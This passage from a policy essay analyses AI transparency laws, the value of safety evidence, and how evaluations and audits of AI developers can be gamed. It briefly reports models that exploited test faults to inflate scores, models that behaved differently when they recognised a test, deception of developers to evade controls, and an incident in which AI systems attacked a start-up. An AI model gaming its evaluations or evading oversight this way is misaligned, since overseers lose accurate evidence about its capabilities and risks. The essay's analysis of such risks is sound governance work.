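|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | deadline depends on severity | within 72 hours | required | deadline depends on severity | required |
| Whistleblower protection | yes | no | yes | yes | no section on it |
| Outside audits | optional, but developers must disclose whether they used one | same as California | required | not required by the AI Act itself | yearly for large developers, continuous for the largest |

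### Which question each instrument can answer

A published framework shows what a company has promised to do if its models become dangerous. Under the FRONTIER Act, the framework would have to set thresholds for catastrophic risk and explain how the company decides when to release a model or use it internally. This makes it an if-then rule, though the company writes it. The framework is relevant to whether developers will respond in time, which some of the concerned participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study thought important, but it provides little evidence of how likely the danger is. The report that accompanies each new model provides more, because it must describe the model's capabilities and the developer's risk assessments.

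Incident reports record real failures, which sceptics have said they would find more persuasive than theory. Which failures get reported depends on the definition of an incident. The FRONTIER Act would cover loss of control, theft of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a "designed evaluation". The break-ins of summer 2026 began as security tests and spread to real companies, so lawyers could argue about whether that clause excludes them, although "loss of control" might cover them anyway.

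Whistleblower protection helps show whether the other documents are true, because an employee may know that a company ran a test and left it out of the report. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the June draft had a section protecting such employees. The July bill has no such section.

Auditors can be asked two quite different things. In Illinois they check whether a company follows its own framework. Under the federal draft they would also judge whether the company's precautions are good enough, which Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* considered the best part of the draft. The July bill keeps this for the very largest developers and defines "good enough" to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor can't apply that standard without an estimate of the risk. The sceptic and the concerned expert could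 inspect the same precautions and reach opposite verdicts, so this kind of audit would move their dispute into the auditor's office. The first kind of audit settles less but is easier for both to accept. (Either kind requires independent auditors, and the bill orders a yearly report to Congress on that.)

Legal protection for independent researchers helps them look for problems that developers' own tests miss. It is not among the four duties that CSIS found everywhere, although the *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor jointly asked for it.

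Monitoring of actual use would show whether people are causing harm with AI and how quickly they are adopting it. This is the evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor most want and that American law does least to produce. The FRONTIER Act's model reports must cover a model's *intended* uses. But large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, which matters a great deal to anyone worried about recursive self-improvement. The policy commentator Dave Kasten, quoted in Transformer, pointed out that Anthropic had been using its Mythos model internally for about a month before the US government knew about it. So the new laws are better designed to produce the evidence that concerned experts want than the evidence that sceptics want.

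### The fifteen goals

Casper and colleagues list fifteen goals that are useful for checking what these laws leave out. One is a government institute to study AI risks. Nine are documents that developers would have to produce: a registration for each frontier model, a description of its intended behaviour, an internal risk assessment, an independent one, a plan for reducing risks, reports on use and effects after release, and accounts of security, computing power and shutdown procedures. The other five are access to these documents (redacted for the public and complete for the authorities), a power for courts to compare different developers' documents, labels on AI-generated content, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

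Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025. The EU met nine of the goals in full and five in part. Canada and the UK each met only one, by having an institute. The United States also had an institute, and it had partial proposals on registration and computing power that had not become law. Only the EU required reports on use and effects after release. None of the seven had given courts the power to compare documents.

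That comparison predates all three state laws. Those laws have since brought risk plans and incident reports to much of the American industry, because the leading developers do business in those states. The FRONTIER Act would add registration and independent assessment nationally, but it would not require developers to account for their computing power or report on how people use their models.

### What the evidence costs

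Critics of SB 53 argued that its requirements could unduly burden developers and inhibit innovation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. There has been little time to measure the burden, but a hypothetical budget can illustrate its scale. Suppose a developer employs 20 people on compliance at $400,000 each and pays $2 million for an audit, a total of $10 million a year. The FRONTIER Act's "large" tier begins at $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, and its "very large" tier at $10 billion. The budget would be about 3% of yearly AI spending for a company at the bottom of the "large" tier and 0.3% for one at the bottom of the "very large" tier.

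In the running example, where a dangerous system does 100 units of harm, the test was worth 0.225 units to the sceptic and 4 to the concerned expert. If the harm is $1 billion, the smallest amount of property damage that counts as catastrophic under the FRONTIER Act, one unit is $10 million, and the test is worth $2.25 million to the sceptic and $40 million to the concerned expert. If the test costs $10 million, only the concerned expert should pay for it. If the harm were $100 billion and a restriction cost $10 billion, the test would be worth $225 million to the sceptic and $4 billion to the concerned expert, and both should pay. The sceptic breaks even when the harm is about $4.4 billion.

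So premise 5 holds fairly easily for people who think a very large disaster is possible and give it about a 1% chance. It fails for the sceptic at 0.12%, for whom this test is worth nothing at any scale. It also fails for everyone if the $10 million buys something much less informative than the test in the example.

Many of the required documents may well be less informative. Suppose the developers of 99% of safe systems would publish a reassuring model report, and so would the developers of 95% of dangerous ones, because they sincerely believed it. Reading such a report would lower the concerned expert's estimate of the chance that a system is dangerous only from 20% to 19.3%. The best reply is that a published framework makes other evidence possible. An auditor or an employee can show that a company broke a specific promise, but not that it fell short of a standard it never stated. Fines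 of up to $1 million per violation per day, as in the FRONTIER Act, give companies a reason to take their promises seriously, but also to keep them vague.

### Small developers and trade secrets

The FRONTIER Act mostly spares start-ups, as its supporters stress, because the costly duties begin with the "large" tier. But the requirements for model reports and incident reports apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever their revenue, and that total includes the original training run and any later "substantial modification". A small company that modifies a very large open model, one that anyone can download, might therefore count as a frontier developer and have to assess the risks of a system that somebody else built. The bill gives regulators 180 days to define a substantial modification, and their definition could solve this problem.

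The threshold also creates a problem for the concerned expert, because the bill exempts anyone who builds an equally capable model with less computing power, and it lets regulators raise the threshold but not lower it. Dean Ball, by then at the Foundation for American Innovation, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin that thresholds based on computing power would become outdated and that governments should regulate companies instead of models. That would suit both sides better, because a company's spending is a decent guide to whether it can afford an audit, even if it doesn't predict danger well.

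Trade secrets are harder to deal with. The law firm ZwillGen points out that lawyers must decide which test results a company can withhold under SB 53. The FRONTIER Act allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and the mechanisms that prevent risks, so a reader might learn that safeguards exist without learning enough to judge them. The usual solution is to give complete documents to the government and auditors, and redacted ones to the public. This protects most secrets, but outside experts must trust the people who have seen the complete documents.

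Disclosure rules can also stop people from writing things down. Ball told Wiblin that young government staff use AI on their personal accounts, partly because freedom-of-information laws could expose what they ask it on official accounts. Engineers who expect regulators to read their risk memos might likewise discuss the worst risks only in person. The documentation duties that Casper and colleagues propose would ensure that formal risk assessments are written down, but not engineers' passing doubts.

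### A first step to licensing

Ball, a prominent sceptic, opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported SB 53 a year later, after newer "reasoning" models had impressed him. This evidence about AI changed his position, though SB 53 was also much milder. He still objected to President Trump's executive order of June 2026, under which developers could voluntarily give the government early access to their models. Transformer reported that he thought the order was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime".

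This fear is reasonable. A government with a register of developers, expert staff and licensed auditors needs only one more power before it can decide which models may exist, and the FRONTIER Act includes a version of it. An auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend the model.

In the running example, a small chance of abuse is enough to turn the sceptic at 1% against testing. Once a testing programme exists, officials might restrict systems even when the test clears them. If the sceptic puts the chance of this above about 2.4%, the programme has negative expected value for them. The concerned expert doesn't share this worry, because they would have restricted the system without a test, and overzealous officials would at worst do the same. The two sides can therefore agree about how trustworthy the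 officials are and still disagree about whether to give them the information.

But the government may impose restrictions even without the FRONTIER Act. On 12 June, days after the order, it used export controls to block access by non-US citizens to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, according to CSIS. Under the Act, a provisional suspension would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify a suspension at a hearing, and the developer could go to court. The Act's process would be the only way a federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. LawAI, a legal research group, thought the June draft was the first serious attempt to deal with such risks in a transparent and legally sound way. A sceptic has good reason to prefer the bill if they expect more restrictions like those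 in June, but not if they expect the government to leave AI alone.

Another option is to separate testing from permission. OpenAI has proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, should evaluate the most capable ones but have no power to approve or block them. This would reassure a sceptic, but it gives up the binding if-then rule that made the test useful to both sides.

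### Weak laws and stronger ones

Concerned experts worry that a transparency law might use up the political support for anything stronger. Legislators could say they had dealt with AI and move on. In the running example, when a sceptic is in charge, a good test is worth 14 units to the concerned expert. A law that produced no useful evidence and made a later, better testing law 10 percentage points less likely would leave that expert 1.4 units worse off in expectation.

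The short record so far does not support this fear. The California and New York legislatures removed mandatory audits from their bills before the governors signed them. Illinois then required audits, and so did the federal draft. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But Illinois is a different state, and no legislature has yet passed a weak law and later strengthened it.

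The more concrete objection concerns pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. The June draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The narrower July bill would stop states from imposing new requirements for audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. The bill would not affect state laws that protect children or govern how people use AI. Since it does not mention whistleblowers, California's protection for them would probably survive.

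The White House argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is inherently interstate and affects national security (Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). The bill's sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of rules. Several AI safety groups rejected the June draft, and the Texas Republican Chip Roy called pre-emption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). One of those groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation, was somewhat warmer about the July version (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026). LawAI thought Congress should not pass the draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The policy analyst Anton Leicht favoured accepting pre-emption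 in exchange for federal powers, because he thought waiting for a better bill would take time the country might not have.

Pre-emption would also limit what researchers can learn. Audits are optional in California and compulsory in Illinois, so in a few years researchers could compare the two and see whether compulsory audits find anything. A single national rule would end that experiment, though it would also produce reports in one format, which are easier to compare across companies. Since no one knows much about which disclosures are informative, it seems better to keep the experiment running for a while, unless federal audits would otherwise never happen.

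### When more information makes people worse off

All these objections assume that information is good but may cost too much. In *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971), Jack Hirshleifer showed that information can make its owner richer while doing nothing for society, or even harming it. His result marks a limit of Good's theorem.

Suppose two farmers own neighbouring fields. One field yields 100 sacks of grain in a wet year and nothing in a dry year, and the other does the reverse. Wet and dry years are equally likely. Before the season the farmers agree to split the harvest equally, so each can count on 50 sacks.

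Now suppose one farmer secretly learns what the weather will be before making any agreement. They can refuse to share and keep all 100 sacks, so the forecast is worth up to 50 sacks to them. But the total harvest is still 100. Whatever they spent on the forecast is wasted from society's point of view, because the forecast only moved grain from one farmer to the other.

If a forecaster instead announces the weather to everyone before the farmers agree to share, the farmer with the lucky field will refuse. Before the announcement, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of 100 sacks or none, rather than a guaranteed 50. Anyone who dislikes risk would want the forecaster to keep quiet. The forecast would be useful to society only if somebody could use it to grow more grain, for example by planting a different crop.

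AI disclosures can do harm in a similar way. A detailed report on how a model helped testers design a weapon can help developers fix the model, but it also gives criminals instructions. When a company reports that a new training method works well, rival companies learn where to spend their money. Each may gain from copying the method, even if all of them would be safer developing AI more slowly. One counterargument is that if every company had to publish its methods immediately, none could keep a lead for long, so each would have less reason to race. Partial disclosure may encourage racing most, because it reveals that a rival is ahead without removing the rival's advantage.

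### The cryptography dispute

This problem arose in practice in early December 2026. After OpenAI and Anthropic used AI to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages, payments and passwords, and told the US government, the National Security Agency asked them to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a *New York Times* story summarised in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. On 5 December the companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

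Anthropic had handled an earlier discovery differently. In July it published an attack that its Mythos Preview model had found on HAWK, a candidate for a US digital signature standard. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Full publication was clearly right because nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack gave attackers nothing to break and kept others from adopting a flawed standard.

Whether a company should publish a weakness in a system already in use depends on whether attackers can exploit it before it is repaired. Suppose that if the company stays silent, there is a 5% chance that attackers will find and use the weakness before anyone repairs it. If publishing the method raises that chance to 20%, because millions of devices take years to update, the company should not publish. It should publish if the repair is a quick software update and publishing lowers the chance to 2%. Telling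 only the people who can make the repair is often better than either publishing or staying silent. However, the more widely a system is used, the more people must know about a weakness before it can be fixed, and the more likely it is that someone will leak it.

Restricted disclosure also leaves everyone outside the companies with weaker evidence. Sceptics may suspect the companies of exaggerating what their models can do, while concerned experts may suspect them of playing down the danger, and neither group can check. The companies could let a few independent cryptographers examine the results and publish a verdict on how serious they are without describing the method. Policymakers would then learn most of what they need to know and attackers would learn much less, although just knowing that a weakness exists encourages people to look for it.

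It also matters who receives the secret. The NSA protects American communications and also breaks into foreign ones, so it can benefit from a weakness nobody else knows about, like the farmer with the private forecast. This does not show that the agency made its request for that reason, but it is a reason to include people outside the agency who would gain only from the repair, and to set a publication date in advance.

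The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser took a position between secrecy and full publication in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026). She supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. In the example above, her argument implies that the 5% estimate for independent discovery is too low and that the chance will keep rising as other countries' models improve. If so, the companies can keep the weaknesses secret for less time, and maintainers of the affected systems need to start replacing them now.

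## How tests and disclosures are gamed

In the running example, a test that flags 80% of dangerous systems and 5% of safe ones leads the sceptic and the concerned expert to the same policy. This assumes nobody has gamed the test. Suppose developers learn how to get dangerous systems through it, so that it flags only 20% of them but still flags 5% of safe ones.

Anyone who knows this should ignore the test. A positive result would raise the sceptic's probability of danger from 1% to only 3.9%, and a negative one would still leave the concerned expert at about 17%. Neither result would move either of them across the 10% line, so the test is worth nothing to them. If they go on trusting it, they do worse than they would with no test.

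| Expected loss | Sceptic | Concerned expert |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 1 | 10 |
| Honest test | 0.775 | 6 |
| Gamed test that they know about | 1 | 10 |
| Gamed test that they trust | 1.3 | 16.8 |

The concerned expert suffers more because they would otherwise have restricted every system. Good's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes people know how reliable their evidence is.

A test can still be useful to people who suspect gaming. For the concerned expert, following the test is better than having no test if it catches more than about 58% of dangerous systems. For the sceptic, the threshold is 55%. If gaming would cut the catch rate to 20%, the concerned expert should still follow the test unless they think the chance that the developer of a dangerous system games it is above 37%. For the sceptic, the limit is 42%. Safeguards therefore need to make gaming fairly unlikely,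 but they don't need to rule it out.

### How developers get a good result

A developer trains to the test when it improves a model's score without improving what the score should measure. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on text from the internet, where benchmark questions circulate, so a model may have seen the answers before the test. The research digest *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) cites two studies of this. One examined 31 language models and found substantial misuse of benchmark data in mathematical reasoning. The other, from January 2026, found that scores rise as more of the test leaks into the training data. Those benchmarks measure ability, but developers can also train to a safety benchmark. A model trained on a published list of harmful requests may refuse everything on the list but comply with a harmful request that isn't on it.

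Models can inflate their own scores too. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model often exploited faults in the tests or broke their rules. Counting those attempts as failures gave 11.3 hours, leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust. A company could have quoted only the first to look cautious, or only the last to impress customers. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

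Developers can also run many tests and publish the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants of its language models on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good variants each get a score with a random error of about 10 points, the highest score will on average overstate the model's quality by about 20 points, even though every score is genuine.

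Suppose the developer in the running example can repeat the safety test in private and needs only one clean result to show the government. If the runs are independent, a dangerous system fails all three of three attempts only 51% of the time, and all seven of seven attempts 21% of the time. Three attempts are enough to leave a concerned expert who trusts the result worse off than with no test. The sceptic is better off with three attempts than with one, because safe systems almost never fail all three, so false alarms nearly disappear. A sceptic may therefore see no harm in retesting that a concerned expert would call cheating.

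The third route is to choose a lenient auditor. Suppose nine auditors each catch 80% of dangerous systems and a tenth catches 20%. If developers of dangerous systems can choose, they will all hire the tenth, and the catch rate will be 20% however good the other nine are. If someone else assigns auditors at random, the catch rate is 74%. Free choice also pressures the other nine to be lenient, because an auditor who finds too many faults may expect to lose clients.

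### Silence as bad news

An economic theory predicts that selective publication will fail. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), argued that a sensible audience will treat silence as a bad sign, and that this forces nearly everyone to disclose.

Five hypothetical developers have systems with a 2%, 6%, 10%, 14% and 18% chance of being dangerous. Each has a test result that proves its figure, which it may withhold but cannot lie about. If all five keep quiet, the government will assume the average, 10%, for each of them. This makes the systems at 2% and 6% look more dangerous than they are, so their developers publish. The average among the other three is 14%, so the developer at 10% publishes too. That leaves an average of 16%, so the developer at 14% publishes.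 Only the developer at 18% has nothing to gain by publishing, and the government can infer its figure from its silence.

The argument requires the audience to know that the developer has a result. Suppose each of the five has only a 50% chance of having run the test, however dangerous its system is. Some silent developers then have nothing to report, so the government cannot assume the worst. Developers with results of 14% and 18% can pass as untested, and the government's best estimate for any silent developer is 11.7%. A developer that expects a bad result also has a reason not to run the test. A legal duty to test removes the excuse of having no result, which a duty to publish only existing tests does not.

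Disclosure must also have few drawbacks for the company. A company that withholds a result to protect a trade secret looks the same as one that is hiding a danger. The audience must also be suspicious when results are withheld, and people often are not. In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) studied films that distributors withheld from critics before release. These films tended to be worse than average, but they earned more at the American box office than similar films that critics had reviewed, apparently because audiences did not infer low quality from the lack of reviews.

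Doctors have also had to rely on selectively published results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared journal articles with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration, which recorded every trial that companies registered with it. Of 74 trials, the agency judged 38 positive, and all but one of those appeared in a journal. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and three were published as the agency had judged them. A doctor reading the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the agency judged 51% positive.

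The agency could tell the difference because it knew about the trials before anyone knew the results. AI developers could likewise register each safety test with a government body before running it. The government could then see when a result was missing and would have good reason to treat that as bad news. A developer could still run unregistered tests first, so the government would also need a way to find those, such as reports from employees or access to company records.

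### The auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on lenient auditors comes from a randomised trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). The state required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

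The trial covered 473 plants over two years. Duflo and colleagues put 233 of them under a new system and left the rest under the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Soon afterwards, technicians repeated the measurements at a random selection of the plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

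Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust from chimneys. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. So the audits caught at most about one in eight offending plants, which is worse than the gamed test in the running example. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. If that reduction applied equally to particulates, they went from catching about one offender in eight to about four in five. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came largely from the incentives rather than from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

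The trial changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements. Repeat measurements also need something definite to measure. Two technicians with working instruments should get similar readings from the same chimney, but two competent AI evaluators can honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous. That makes it harder to catch lenient AI auditors without also accusing honest ones.

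### Volkswagen on the road

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests run by honest testers with no stake in the result. The company had installed software that recognised the laboratory procedure and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. More auditors using the same procedure would not have caught this.

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson and colleagues at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens that passed in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which ruled out the explanation that any diesel car would do badly on the road.

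Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year after the study appeared, and it recalled cars for a repair that did not solve the problem. It admitted the deception in September 2015, only after regulators had repeated the road tests and threatened to block sales of the next year's models by withholding approval. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The nearest equivalent for AI is to compare a model's test results with its behavior in ordinary use, based on records that the developer did not select. This should work well for common failures but much less well for the rare catastrophes that worry some experts, because months of ordinary use may contain no example of one.

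A surprise check deters cheating only if the punishment is large enough. Suppose that passing a test is worth $500 million to a developer, that a check exposes gaming one time in five, and that the developer keeps the $500 million even when caught. The penalty must exceed $2.5 billion to deter gaming. The FRONTIER Act's maximum is $1 million a day, so a single violation would have to continue for almost seven years to cost that much. Losing permission to sell, as Volkswagen risked, is a stronger threat.

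### Who pays and who chooses

Several AI companies had promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, set out five requirements in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*.

1. Evaluators should be independent, with full editorial control and no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Companies should use several evaluators with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree.
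3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, their findings and the access they had.
4. Companies should not be able to retaliate, and evaluators should have funding that would survive an unflattering report.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees.

More than 100 people signed, including Narayanan and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. So people on both sides of the larger dispute agree on what an honest evaluation requires, as the weak version of the value-of-information argument predicts.

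The conditions omit most of what changed in Gujarat. Companies may still choose their evaluators and pay them for the evaluation itself, and nobody has to repeat a sample of the work. Forbidding payment for good results is sensible, but an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient even if the fee is fixed. The fourth condition partly addresses this, if someone creates the funding it calls for.

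Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) go further in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want full disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms. They also call for urgent work on paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, and for an oversight body for auditors, modelled on the one that inspects American accounting firms. Miles Brundage, who directs the auditing institute AVERI, has since suggested a common fund paid for by the industry, or a rule under which companies "can pay but not select". Either would come close to the Gujarat system, but no government has yet tried either on AI audits.

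For now, much of the money comes from philanthropy, which is not fully separate from the companies. The *Independence and Transparency Policy* of Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, discloses that in 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. It received nothing directly from AI developers and had carried out no paid evaluations. The donors cannot dictate its findings, but those who own shares in their employer would lose money if a damning report hurt the company.

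In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that this is a general pattern. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that inspected oil companies. A follow-up post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman 2026), examines the Forum's 19-page standard for independent evaluations. The standard's employment question covers only work for the company or its direct competitors at the time of the evaluation, not a job the evaluator left last month or is negotiating. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosure that one member of the team behind its November 2026 assessment of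 Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job.

Stricter disclosure would take little effort, but it would fix only some of this, because few people understand the most advanced AI systems and many of those who do have worked for the companies that make them. A long waiting period would exclude some of the most capable evaluators.

Some critics have the opposite worry about the same ties. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on evaluators for being close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI. A concerned expert may suspect that an evaluator with friends at Anthropic will miss dangers, while a sceptic may suspect that one funded by people who fear AI will find dangers that aren't there. The Forum's rule on payment does not address the sceptic's complaint, because the suspected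 bias comes from conviction. Using evaluators with different outlooks, as the second condition requires, would do more to reduce that bias.

Evaluators' published work gives some grounds for trusting them. In May, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A captured evaluator would be very unlikely to publish either criticism. But in Gujarat, researchers had to repeat the auditors' measurements to find out how lenient the auditors were, and nobody has done that for AI evaluators.

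### Several evaluators at once

Using several evaluators makes it harder for a developer to benefit from choosing a lenient one. Suppose a developer hires an auditor who catches 20% of dangerous systems, and the government adds one who catches 80%. If the government restricts a system whenever either auditor objects, and the auditors make mistakes independently, it will catch 84% of dangerous systems, but false alarms will almost double, to 9.75%. The concerned expert's expected loss is then 5.7, slightly lower than with one honest test, while the sceptic's is 1.2, higher than with no test. The two sides could therefore agree to hire both auditors and still disagree about what to do when only one objects.

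The calculation also assumes that testers make mistakes independently. Several laboratories running the same emissions test would all have passed the Volkswagens, and several AI evaluators using the same public benchmark could all miss the same danger. It is better for evaluators to use different methods, which the Forum's call for different expertise should encourage.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four outside groups in November 2026: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, so a rival may still hold a stake in one of OpenAI's assessors. The Forum's standard would require Goodfire to disclose such a stake but would not forbid the arrangement. In theory, an evaluator with ties to a rival has a reason to be harsh, and pairing it with one that has a reason to be lenient might even help.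 Evaluators with no ties to the company being assessed or its rivals would be safer.

### Access and hidden questions

Evaluators who see only a finished model can miss whatever the developer did to make it pass. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem that led OpenAI's systems to attack the start-up Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Access to earlier versions and training records could also show whether a developer had fixed a fault or only trained the model to stop showing it on the test. The argument is good, but Apollo sells its expertise in such assessments and would benefit if companies accepted it.

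Companies have started to give evaluators more access, within limits. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, took no payment except free use of its models, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell well short of that. None of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages, and Apollo Research's staff had to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI had not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to others and that it expected to deepen the relationships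 over time. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the limits it worked under, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Readers can then at least discount a clean result for what the evaluators could not see.

Good access alone does not stop a developer determined to game a review. After METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) appeared, METR cautioned that its practices at the time would not be robust against a developer that tried to do so. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits, and only at the highest can auditors rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. But by the earlier calculation, the concerned expert needs only enough assurance to put the chance of gaming below 37%, which a less demanding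 audit might provide.

One technical remedy for training to the test is to hide the questions from the developer. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes a pilot in summer 2026 in which AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on safety questions that Google could not see, while AVERI could not see the model's inner workings. Both sides placed their encrypted secrets in a protected part of a computer that would run only code they had both approved. This added less than 5% to the computing cost, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and checking code. The pilot was incomplete, because AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code and Google's own services helped to verify the set-up. The model was also small enough to run on a single chip. Hiding the questions does not prevent selective publication either, since AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence and no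 scores were published.

Illinois has passed the first American law to require outside audits of AI developers. From 1 January 2028, developers with revenue above $500 million must commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. As in Gujarat before the trial, the audited companies will commission the audits themselves. The law covers too few companies for Illinois to repeat an experiment on 473 plants, but the state could divide each audit into parts, assign some of them to auditors at random, and pay a second team from a common fund to redo a random sample without warning.

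## Whether the evidence arrives in time and is acted on

Premise 3 of the argument is that the evidence arrives before the decision it bears on and that someone acts on it. Even if the Illinois audits are honest, they will come too late if the decisive mistake happens in 2027, and they will change nothing if officials don't act on them.

### Keeping a choice open

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, put a value on waiting for evidence before starting a project that nobody can undo. Suppose a government could flood a valley to build a dam worth 60. The unspoilt valley is worth either nothing or 100, with equal probability, and biologists will know which within a year. The valley's average value is 50, so a planner who compares averages builds the dam. If the planner waits instead, they can keep the valley if it proves to be worth 100 and build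 the dam if it doesn't, which gives an average of 80. Waiting is therefore better as long as it costs less than 20, the gain over building now, which is called an option value. Henry showed that people who treat an uncertain value as if it were its average will choose the irreversible project too often.

In the running example, the option value equals the value of the test. Suppose that, for the sceptic, leaving the system alone means letting its developer publish the weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run a copy. Nobody can recall published weights, so a later test result would be useless. Keeping the model on the developer's servers until the test is over preserves the 0.225 units that the test is worth to the sceptic. Likewise, the concerned expert would lose the 4 units that the test is worth to them if legislators could never repeal a restriction, because a reassuring result could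 no longer lift it.

Both sides can therefore appeal to irreversibility. Concerned experts point out that nobody can take back published weights or bring back the dead. Sceptics can reply that lost benefits are just as permanent. Amodei, who is not a sceptic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Repealing a law that delays a cure does not help the people who died in the meantime. Controls can also outlast their purpose. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock warn that governments that act too early may lock in badly designed rules. When both choices can do permanent damage, the 1974 result no longer favours either one, and people have to compare probabilities and losses as before.

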